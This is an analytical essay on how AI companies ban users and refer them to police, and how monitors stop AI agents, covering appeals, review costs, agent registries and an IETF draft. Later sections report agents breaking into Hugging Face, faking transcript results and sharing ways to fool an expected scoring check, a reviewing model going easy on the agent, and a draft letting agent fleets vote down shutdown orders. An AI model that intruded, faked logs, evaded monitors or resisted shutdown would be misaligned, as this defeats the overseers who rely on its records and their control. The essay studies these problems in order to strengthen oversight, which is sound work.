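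Reviewing every ban properly would be expensive. Spending five minutes on each of the 11.4 million bans that Anthropic imposed in the first half of 2026 would have required more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals would have required about 150 reviewers. A company of Anthropic's size could therefore give every appeal a serious human review even if it left most bans to software.

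An appeal, however, is of limited use to a user who does not know what to answer. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user called rvarella denied doing what the ban email alleged and asked how to disprove an accusation they did not understand. OpenAI's support staff replied that the outcome of the review was unchanged and that they could not provide "any additional information regarding the enforcement decision". Outsiders cannot tell whether rvarella broke a rule, but an innocent user would have been just as unable to respond.

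As with benefit checks, too much detail could help fraudsters avoid detection. But a notice could give the rule and the time of the conversation without revealing how the classifier works, such as "We closed your account because a conversation on 3 June at 14:10 asked for help breaking into a company's network." A security tester could respond with the contract showing that the company had hired her. Someone whose password had been stolen could show that she was on a plane at the time.

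### What Anthropic's figures show

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). In the next six months, it banned almost eight times as many accounts and reversed about 25 times as many bans (Anthropic, 2026). It gives no reason for the rise. The table also includes the second half of 2024, when Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts (Anthropic, 2025), and the first half of 2025, when it banned 690,000 (Anthropic, August 2025).

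| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither percentage is the error rate, because some wrongly banned users never appeal. The error rate also depends on which accounts are counted. Suppose that 1.4 million of the 1.45 million accounts banned in late 2025 were fakes that fraudsters had created in bulk, and the other 50,000 belonged to ordinary people. If 10,000 of those people had done nothing wrong, 0.7% of all bans would be mistaken, but the rate among ordinary people would be 20%. The 1,700 reversals would have helped about one in six of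 the people wrongly banned. This breakdown is invented, and the real error rate could be much lower.

Fake accounts may also explain much of the rise in 2026, but if the extra ten million had all been abandoned fakes, the share of bans that led to an appeal should have fallen sharply. It fell only from 3.6% to 3.5%. Fraudsters can automate appeals too, so this is weak evidence that ordinary users were affected. The 42,000 reversals are stronger evidence, because in each case Anthropic decided the ban should not stand. The higher success rate could mean Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously.

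Anthropic still discloses more than OpenAI. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child-safety reports, but none for bans, appeals or referrals to the police. Anthropic could make its figures far more informative by counting bans of paid accounts at least a month old separately from bans made within a day of an account's creation. It could then have staff re-check a random sample from each group.

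### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 a fault at OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the company's status updates, gives the timeline. OpenAI reported a problem at 13:26 UTC and identified the wrongful suspensions within two hours. That evening it said that everyone affected should have received an email, then found more affected users 26 minutes later. It closed the incident the next morning, after restoring the accounts.

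This was a quick systemic remedy, but OpenAI's updates did not include the cause of the fault or the number of accounts involved. Rvarella's ban email also arrived on 5 June, and the appeal failed. OpenAI may have been right that this ban was unrelated to the fault, but the user had no way to check. The company could have re-run the corrected system on every ban from that day and told the users who were still banned that it had done so.

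### When a whole organisation loses access

In *Account banned with no warning, no explanation*, another user of OpenAI's forum described a ban linked to their company's account. The ban also ended their access to ChatGPT, their personal subscription and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. They had years of conversations in the account.

The consequences can be worse for a business whose products rely on a model through a connection called an API. If the provider closes the API account, those products can stop working for all of the business's customers. The developer post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* warns that a ban may not affect access, administration, appeals and billing in the same way. For instance, an administrator who can't log in might be unable to cancel a subscription that the company is still paying for.

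Closing a whole organisation's account also multiplies the effect of false flags. Suppose each employee has a 0.1% chance per year of being wrongly flagged for something serious, and a single flag closes the account for everyone. In a company with *n* employees, the chance of a wrongful closure within a year is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each employee has a one in a thousand chance of being falsely flagged, and the flags are independent, the chance of at least one false flag among 500 employees is about 39%. If a single flag suspends the whole organization's access, each employee's risk of losing access through a false flag is therefore about 39% instead of 0.1%, even though the classifier is no less accurate.

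API customers face a similar problem, because Anthropic bases its warnings to them on the level of violations across the whole account. If 30 of a shop's 20,000 customers type abusive requests into its chatbot, the shop gets the warning. Such warnings are a useful way to push businesses to supervise their products, but they are fair only if Anthropic identifies the requests so that the shop can block those 30 people.

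A provider could start by suspending only the employee or API key that the software flagged. It would still need to cut off the whole organisation immediately if many of its accounts took part in an attack, or if the business was a front for criminals. In other cases, a few days' notice would let the business move to another supplier. Anthropic distinguishes between an organisation "on hold" for unusual activity and its members' own accounts, and members can ask for a review of the hold.

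Reviews also need deadlines. A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity wrote in *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026) that Google had promised to restore the account within 72 hours of an appeal, but that it was still suspended after more than 90 hours. A programmer with work due may lose a client in that time, even if the appeal succeeds.

### Which laws apply

In the EU, a banned user's rights depend on what kind of service the chatbot is. Under the Digital Services Act, any hosting service must give reasons for a suspension, but only a platform that spreads material to the public must also offer a complaint procedure and outside review. Private conversations with a chatbot are not public, but ChatGPT users can also build and publish their own versions of it, called GPTs.

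*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what users enter, and that GPTs give it some features of a platform. If this is right, someone banned over a private conversation should receive reasons under the EU Digital Services Act, but may have no right to an outside review. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under the Act's complaint procedure. It also says that OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions in its EU data, so those figures can't show how many people lost access. Anthropic says that only some parts of Claude.ai fall under the Act.

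On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot with that status (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties, which include risk assessments and independent audits (PPC Land, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). These duties do not give banned users a new appeal, and the Commission has not designated the chat function in its own right (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). But OpenAI's risk assessment must cover fundamental rights, so the Commission could reasonably ask how often the company bans people by mistake.

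Coding tools and APIs usually publish nothing, so their users depend mostly on the contract. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, advises businesses to check whether their contract guarantees notice, time to fix a problem and an appeal. The GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions could help a freelancer who earns a living with a coding tool, since losing it might count as a significant effect. They do not protect companies, because the GDPR covers only people. American users depend on the contract and any statute that applies.

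### The Tumbler Ridge attack

A ban takes away a service, whereas a report to the police can lead to a search or an arrest. Al-Sibai reported that when OpenAI announced in 2025 that it might tell the police about users who threatened others, many people objected to the company scanning their conversations. The next year, OpenAI faced the opposite criticism.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at her former school before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that software had flagged the account and that staff had considered whether to tell the police. They did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's threshold required. After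 the attack, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient", DW reported. The province sued OpenAI and Altman in September. It alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Guardian report. No court has tested this claim. OpenAI has also refused to give the province the attacker's chat history, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). Without it, the public can't judge whether the messages met the threshold.

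The detection software worked in this case, and people reviewed the flag. The critical decision was how much evidence to require before referring the account to police. The case also shows that a ban does little to prevent violence, since OpenAI could no longer monitor the banned account and the attacker used another. Nobody knows whether a police visit in June would have stopped the attack the following February, but police had no chance to try because OpenAI banned the account without referring it to them.

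OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to police, so a user no longer needs to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. A looser threshold means more false referrals. OpenAI has argued that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person "distress", according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm.

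An invented example gives an idea of the trade-off. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack:

| Threshold | Planners referred | Planners missed | Innocent people referred | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Loose | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

The looser threshold finds 15 more planners but produces 9,000 more false referrals, or 600 for each additional planner. If one planner in ten would have attacked and the police could stop half of those attacks, it takes 12,000 false referrals to prevent one attack. Having a short, calm conversation with 12,000 people might be justified if it saves the lives of several children. Sending armed officers to 12,000 homes would not be, and could get somebody killed. The right threshold therefore depends partly on what the police do with a referral.

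### A fair rule for referrals

A fair rule would start with a published threshold that covers serious, credible threats even when the user has given no date or target. Reviewers should read the surrounding conversation, because a novelist and a person planning a murder may type the same sentence. A manager who rejects a reviewer's recommendation to make a referral should have to record the reasons, and an independent reviewer could then examine the disagreement within hours. This process would have been valuable in the Tumbler Ridge case if British Columbia's allegation is true, and it would also protect OpenAI if the allegation is false.

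The report to the police should include only the relevant messages, and should explain how sure the company is and any evidence against its conclusion. OpenAI's published policy (2025) normally requires legal process before the company gives police a user's data, except in an emergency. In a referral, the company volunteers the information, so no judge reviews the disclosure first. That is acceptable for an urgent threat, but the police should still need legal process to obtain the rest of the user's conversations.

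In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. In 12,614 of them, software had matched an image to a known abuse image, while 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. A match to a known image is much stronger evidence than a classifier's prediction, and whoever receives a report should know which it is based on.

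*Goldberg*-style notice before a police referral would be dangerous, because it could prompt an attacker to act sooner or destroy evidence. The company should instead tell the person afterwards, so that they can correct the record, unless the police show that secrecy is still necessary. The police should have to justify any extension every few months. If the company later decides that it misread the conversation, it should tell the police as well as restore the account, because the person may otherwise remain in a police file as a possible killer.

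Companies can respond to weaker signs of danger with milder steps than calling the police. OpenAI can already alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if staff see signs of acute distress. This may help a teenager in crisis, but it could do harm if the teenager fears that parent.

To check their decisions, companies should re-read a random sample of the cases they referred to the police and a sample of those they did not. They should publish the number of referrals and, where the police can share it, how many proved justified. OpenAI's figures on government requests count only requests it received, not reports it made on its own initiative.

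When a company loosens its criteria for reporting users to the police, it should also review the accounts it has already banned. According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI was working on its new criteria several months before late February 2026, so it may have started before the attack. If so, reviewing accounts it had already banned for violence might have brought the attacker's messages to the police in time.

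## When an AI monitor stops another AI system

Companies also use software to monitor AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan tasks and carry them out with tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. When a monitor flags an agent's action, it can pause the agent, narrow its permissions, revoke its login credentials or disconnect it. Someone who loses a ChatGPT account knows it has happened, but the people who lose out when a monitor stops an agent may never have heard of either system.

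### Who loses when an agent stops

Suppose a payroll company runs an agent that pays the 2,000 employees of a supermarket chain. At 4 p.m. on a Friday, an hour before the bank's cut-off, the bank's monitor flags the payments as possible theft and revokes the agent's credential. The agent's operator (the payroll company), its user (the supermarket chain) and the employees who depend on its work have done nothing wrong.

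The payroll company is in the best position to object, because it has the agent's logs and a contract with the bank. The supermarket can confirm that it ordered the payments. The employees know the least, although they have the most to lose. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a review of technical work on agents, finds that people who did not give an agent its task are the least able to contest its actions. Without notice and a reference number for the action, they cannot find the process they want to contest. The review is about harm that agents do, but employees whose wages are missing because a monitor stopped an agent have the same problem.

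The employees still need their wages, though, and the bank could keep the agent disconnected while a payroll manager approves the payments by hand. When a monitor stops an agent, a person can often finish the work during the dispute, whereas someone who loses a benefit or an account usually has to wait until the dispute ends. A manual fallback and a prompt warning of any delay help people in the employees' position more than a hearing on whether the monitor was right.

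The operator's position depends on who runs the monitor. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. The table applies their distinction to disputed stops:

| Setting | Example | Who can restore the agent? | Where can the operator object? |
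|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs all the agents | A company stops its own agent | The company | Internally |
| Several organisations share agreed rules | A marketplace stops a seller's agent | The marketplace | Under the dispute terms of the agreement |
| No common authority | Websites block an unfamiliar agent | Each website, for itself | Often nowhere |

Reid and colleagues recommend that shared environments have agreements naming arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods. These terms are meant for unfair bargains between agents, but they would also suit disputes over whether a monitor should have stopped a system. They matter because the stopped system's operator, like a banned user, depends mostly on the contract.

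### Whether the agent has a claim of its own

Most proposals treat stopping an AI agent as an action against the person or organisation behind it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that other parties narrow an agent's standing in proportion to a verified breach and restore it after a remedy, with the legal effect falling on the legal person behind the agent. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that existing liability, property and corporate law can hold someone accountable without giving AI systems rights. They also warn that legal personhood for AI agents could let companies escape liability by shifting it to an agent.

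They also see advantages, since businesses may be more willing to deal with an agent they can sue. Argentina's Congress is considering a bill on companies owned by people and run by agents, and Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. Such a company could presumably contest a stop in its own name, but only in the ways companies already can.

Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that the law might one day have to recognise some AI systems as natural persons, if those systems could reason, take moral responsibility, keep promises and persist as the same individual, and perhaps if they were conscious. They do not think today's language models qualify, and they do not advocate building systems that would. They are responding to an objection from Yoshua Bengio, Mustafa Suleyman and others that giving AI rights would make a dangerous system harder to switch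 off.

Their answer depends on the difference between suspension and deletion. If an operator saves a system's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and its current state, the system can resume later. A suspension therefore limits the system's liberty without ending its existence, and a balancing test like the one in *Mathews* would allow it. A monitoring AI could suspend a system at once. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, and a representative the system had named in advance would speak for it. The government would have to justify a continued suspension at regular reviews. Deletion as a punishment would require a trial and a higher standard of proof.

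Alexander and Simon add that a credible promise to switch a system back on would give it less reason to resist shutdown. That works only if the system cares about its own continuation and believes the promise, and a developer can't count on either. For today's agents, a hearing on the agent's behalf would add little, because the operator already has a reason to make the agent's case. But the operator should save the agent's state, both to resume the work and to give a reviewer evidence. Saving it would also let people restore the system if they later concluded that they had owed it something.

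### A thousand wrong stops a day

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 agent actions a day and wrongly stops 0.1% of them, or 1,000. If each wrong stop is a five-minute pause, the agents lose about 83 working hours in total, and most users never notice. But if one of the 1,000 revokes a payroll credential, 2,000 people may get their wages on Monday instead of Friday. Both stops count equally in the error rate. That rate may also rise, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

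How much review a stop deserves depends on what the review can save. Let *q* be the chance that the stop is wrong, *L* the loss that a timely review would prevent if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of the review. A review is worthwhile if

*qL* > *c*, or equivalently *L* > *c* / *q*

Suppose the monitor also makes 500 correct stops a day, so that two thirds of its 1,500 stops are wrong, and that a 20-minute review costs $20. A review is then worth its cost if reversing a wrong stop would prevent a loss of more than $30. A five-minute pause ends before anybody opens the file, so reviewing it saves nothing. If 100 of the 2,000 employees each pay a $30 overdraft fee, the payroll stop costs them $3,000, a hundred times the threshold. Reviewing that stop would be worthwhile even if only 1% of such stops were wrong, because the threshold would then be $2,000.

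The size of the loss determines whether a person should look at the stop, and how reversible it is determines by when. At 4:10 p.m. a review can still save the whole $3,000. At 5:01 p.m. it can save nothing, although it may help the employees to get compensation. This suggests a scale:

| Effect of the stop | Example | Review | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brief pause that ends automatically | A five-minute hold on a web search | Staff re-check a random sample | Weekly |
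| A delay without lasting loss | An overnight hold on a sales report | A person, if the operator objects | The next working day |
| Loss of money or a service for other people | A revoked credential during a payroll run | A person who can restore access or arrange a substitute | Before the loss occurs |
| A permanent loss | Deletion of the agent's saved state | A person who took no part in the stop, after hearing the operator | Before the deletion |

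The last row returns to the *Goldberg* rule that a hearing must come first. A suspended agent can do no more harm, so no emergency justifies deleting it before the operator has replied. Some losses, such as a missed hospital appointment, have no obvious price and belong in the third or fourth row.

The scale also saves a lot of work. Giving all 1,500 stops a 20-minute review would take about 71 people working seven hours a day. Suppose 1,350 of the stops are brief pauses, 135 are harmless delays and 15 affect other people. Even if operators object to every delay, spending 20 minutes on each delay and an hour on each stop that affects other people would take 60 hours, or about nine reviewers.

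Reid and colleagues recommend a similar division for agents' actions, with automatic rules for low-risk, reversible ones and human review for those that are irreversible, external or unfamiliar. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would require the owner's renewed approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Both proposals rank actions by the danger of allowing them, which differs from the danger of stopping them. Stopping a payroll run is dangerous, but so is allowing it, because a real thief could take the supermarket's entire payroll. The bank should therefore hold the payments and telephone the supermarket before it revokes anything.

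The monitor can't detect that a stop will delay wages unless someone gives it that information. Operators could register important deadlines in advance, though some would mark every deadline as urgent. The bank can check a claim that wages are due against its own records, which would show a similar batch of payments every month.

### Stopping, notifying and correcting

Measures against people often have to wait for a hearing because the person may otherwise lose their income before their case is heard. An AI agent doesn't depend on an income, and a dangerous one can do a lot of damage before a hearing can be arranged. Stopping it before the hearing is usually right if the stop is short or a person can take over its work.

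But interrupting an agent can also cause harm. If the bank cuts off the payroll agent after it has paid 1,200 of the 2,000 employees, and the operator simply restarts the task, the agent may pay those 1,200 people twice. *When Agents Act Unwatched* found only two technical works that clearly described recovery or rollback, and warns that repeating a task may worsen its effects outside the system. The operator has to check what the agent has already done before restarting it. Reid and colleagues add that stopping a supervising agent can leave its sub-agents running, so the shutdown signal has to reach them too.

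Notifying the operator should be easier than notifying a benefit claimant, because software can do it within seconds. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for reporting an agent's state. A human supervisor or a safety program could mark an agent as under review or quarantined, which would override the agent's own report. The record would show who set the mark, so the payroll company would know whom to contact. The protocol excludes prompts and replies, which protects privacy but means the record can't show whether the stop was justified. The operator needs a second message that identifies the flagged action, the rule applied and a person who can restore access.

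*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain, sensibly quarantines a faulty agent first and applies ordinary sanctions only if nobody repairs it in time. But the protocol notifies the operator at "higher escalation levels", and an operator who hasn't heard of a quarantine can't make the repair. Robodebt showed the danger of holding silence against people who may never have seen a message. Punishment also makes less sense for an agent that keeps no memory between tasks, because the experience can't deter it. The length of a stop should therefore depend on the remaining risk, and the stop should end when the operator has fixed the fault.

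*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says that an operator contesting a stop needs to reconstruct what the agent had permission to do, who gave that permission, and which content influenced the agent. In the payroll case, three companies hold parts of that record. Reid and colleagues suggest that each participant sign the record of its own agents' actions and that a shared, tamper-evident log combine these records. A company can't quietly change its account after signing it, though the signature doesn't prove that the account is true.

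Systemic remedies carry over especially well to AI agents. Suppose a new rule treats any file of more than 1,500 payments as theft and has caused 600 of the day's 1,000 wrong stops. An engineer could withdraw the rule, run the saved actions through the corrected monitor and release all 600 agents within minutes, without waiting for anyone to appeal. Their operators would still have to check the interrupted tasks, and other companies may have blocked the agents too. Reid and colleagues note that without a central provider, an issuer has no reliable way to tell everyone that it has revoked a credential. It would have the same problem telling them that the revocation was a mistake.

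### When one model reviews another

A company with 1,500 stops a day may want to use a second model to review appeals, but both models may make the same mistakes. Suppose the second model is wrong in 10% of all cases. If its errors were independent of the monitor's, it would confirm about 100 of the 1,000 wrong stops. If it shares half of the monitor's mistakes, it will confirm 500, and each of those operators will be told that an independent check upheld the stop.

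Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This is good evidence of shared errors, but it covers only cases where both models failed, so it doesn't show how many wrong stops a second model would confirm. A company can measure that directly by giving the second model stops that people have already found to be wrong. Using a model from another developer may help, though Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents from several companies spent days looking for a contact list that one of the agents had invented.

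A model can also be too lenient toward an agent. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse records of agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. A model's review can help sort appeals, but a person should decide any appeal in which other people could lose something.

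### Explanations that teach evasion

Benefit agencies worry that explanations help fraudsters. The worry is stronger with AI agents, which can quickly pass on what they learn to many others. In the Hugging Face case, agents' written reasoning showed that they expected a scoring program to read their transcripts. They worked on ways to fake those transcripts and shared the methods, although OpenAI had not set up that check. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the conditions that trigger automatic limits on shared resources, so that agents can't game them.

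The human operator should still get an explanation of the stop, through a separate channel. The bank could write, "We stopped a batch of 2,000 payments because it resembled a theft", without revealing the 1,500-payment limit. The payroll company could then show the supermarket's instruction. If the dispute is about the limit itself, an independent reviewer could examine it in private, as a court can with a trade secret.

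If the operator trains the agent to avoid flags, the agent may learn to hide the flagged behaviour instead of stopping it. Reid and colleagues therefore advise against using safety monitors' scores as a training signal for agents.

### AIGA's quarantine and appeal

One proposal does include an appeal for stopped agents. Aylward (2026), in *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*, describes a network of regional authorities that would certify agents, approve their riskier actions and analyse their logs. Aylward submitted it as an individual in January 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document and not an adopted standard, and was set to expire on 30 July.

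An agent could go into quarantine if it failed certification, if it repeatedly broke the rules, or if the protected software that enforces those rules on it failed an integrity check. The authority would publish a signed quarantine list every 15 minutes. Cloud companies would refuse service to the agents on the list, and internet providers would block them. Quarantine would be much more severe than a pause because it would cut an agent off from almost everything at once.

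The appeal process takes up a single sentence of the draft:

| Question | AIGA's answer |
|---|---|
| Who can appeal? | The operator |
| Who decides? | An "independent review board", with no rules on its membership |
| How fast? | Faster in emergencies, with no deadline |
| On what evidence? | Not specified |
| Does the quarantine continue during the appeal? | Not specified |

Abiri argues that a credible second look needs a set timetable, an impartial reviewer, reasons and a remedy. Of these, AIGA provides only an impartial reviewer, and even that is uncertain. The draft makes a separate council of human reviewers responsible for policy, exceptions and audits. If its members also heard appeals, they would be judging cases under policies they had helped set.

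The missing evidence rule would be easy to add. Under AIGA, each agent keeps a signed log of its attempted actions, their authorisation and their results. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so later changes can be detected. The authority could send the operator the relevant entries with the quarantine notice. The lack of a deadline is a bigger problem. Even after a successful appeal, an agent might have to wait up to 15 minutes for the next list. The payroll company had only an hour, so it would need a decision within about 45 minutes.

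The draft gives some agents a faster remedy than it gives their operators. If an authority orders a fleet of high-risk agents to shut down and the agents' own policy treats the order as abnormal, the agents can vote on it. The draft's example is an order to shut down a hospital. If more than 75% reject the order, the fleet ignores it, restricts its own operation and alerts the human reviewers.

Letting the agents vote on a shutdown is meant to protect people against a hacked or malicious authority, which is a real danger. But copies of the same model are likely to vote the same way, so a fleet with a shared fault could vote to keep running. The hospital has no vote, although its staff know best what a shutdown would do to patients. AIGA already requires signatures from several regions for a fleet-wide shutdown. Adding a short delay that hospital staff could trigger would protect patients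 better than the agents' vote.

### Agent registries

A monitor can notify an agent's operator only if it can identify them. Hadfield and colleagues propose a registry, based on a workshop they held in August 2026 with 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. An outside organisation would link each agent to a responsible person or company and give it an identifier. Like a licence plate, the identifier would not reveal the owner's name, but other parties could ask the registry to trace it when necessary. A separate profile could describe the agent's underlying model, its permissions and who had approved them.

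For disputed stops, the profile should also contain an emergency contact and any deadlines that other people depend on. The bank's monitor could then have reached the payroll company within seconds. The registry would need to distinguish individual copies of an agent, as Reid and colleagues recommend for identity systems in general. Otherwise, a flag on one copy might disconnect a thousand others that are working properly for other customers. If all the copies share a dangerous fault, the registry should make it possible to find and stop them together.

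Because registration would be voluntary at first, many agents would remain unregistered. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. That is roughly 88 agents per person. They also note that no widely trusted body issues identities to agents on the open internet.

If a registry did become universal, removing an agent from it could amount to a ban everywhere, so the registry would need its own notice and appeal procedure, with a reviewer who does not work for it. Hadfield and colleagues would let a neutral third party hold sensitive data and disclose it only through due process of law after an agent had caused harm. That protects the owner's privacy, but an employee with missing wages may first need to know which company to complain to. The registry could forward the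 complaint without revealing the owner's name.

### Independent fact-finding after an incident

A quick review can restore a credential, but a serious incident needs a longer investigation, and the company under investigation usually holds most of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues' inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can establish under those conditions. Investigators Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on 26 August 2026, about six weeks after the attack.

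OpenAI set the dates the inquiry could cover, and it agreed with the investigators on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The inquiry's scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's own investigation. The investigators could request data and interview staff, but they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

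The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who depends on future invitations is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to enter.

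On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 agent transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can show how an attack worked but may leave out a lot of relevant activity. After the investigators raised this problem, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To test how complete their collection was, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the agents' shared message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. A reviewer of a disputed stop could use the same method to check the operator's log against the monitor's.

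The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, because in about 7% of them agents had faked some of the recorded results of their own commands. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out more convincing ones. The authoritative copy of a log must therefore be kept where the agent cannot reach it.

The records were also far too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did much of the analysis. It produced well over a thousand pages, some with errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked what they could by hand. Having at least one unrelated model analyze the same records would have been a sensible further check, although it might have made some of the same errors.

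The inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did, but its scope did not cover whether OpenAI had taken adequate precautions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations, which could take weeks or months, to examine whether training caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. A reader commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American air crash, and suggested that the law should require it for incidents above a set severity.

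Companies have good reasons to keep some details from the public, such as security holes they have not yet repaired. Those reasons don't justify withholding the details from an investigator or letting the company choose which dates the investigation covers. A law could let the investigator set the scope, copy the logs before anyone deletes them, and examine the monitor's records along with the agents'.
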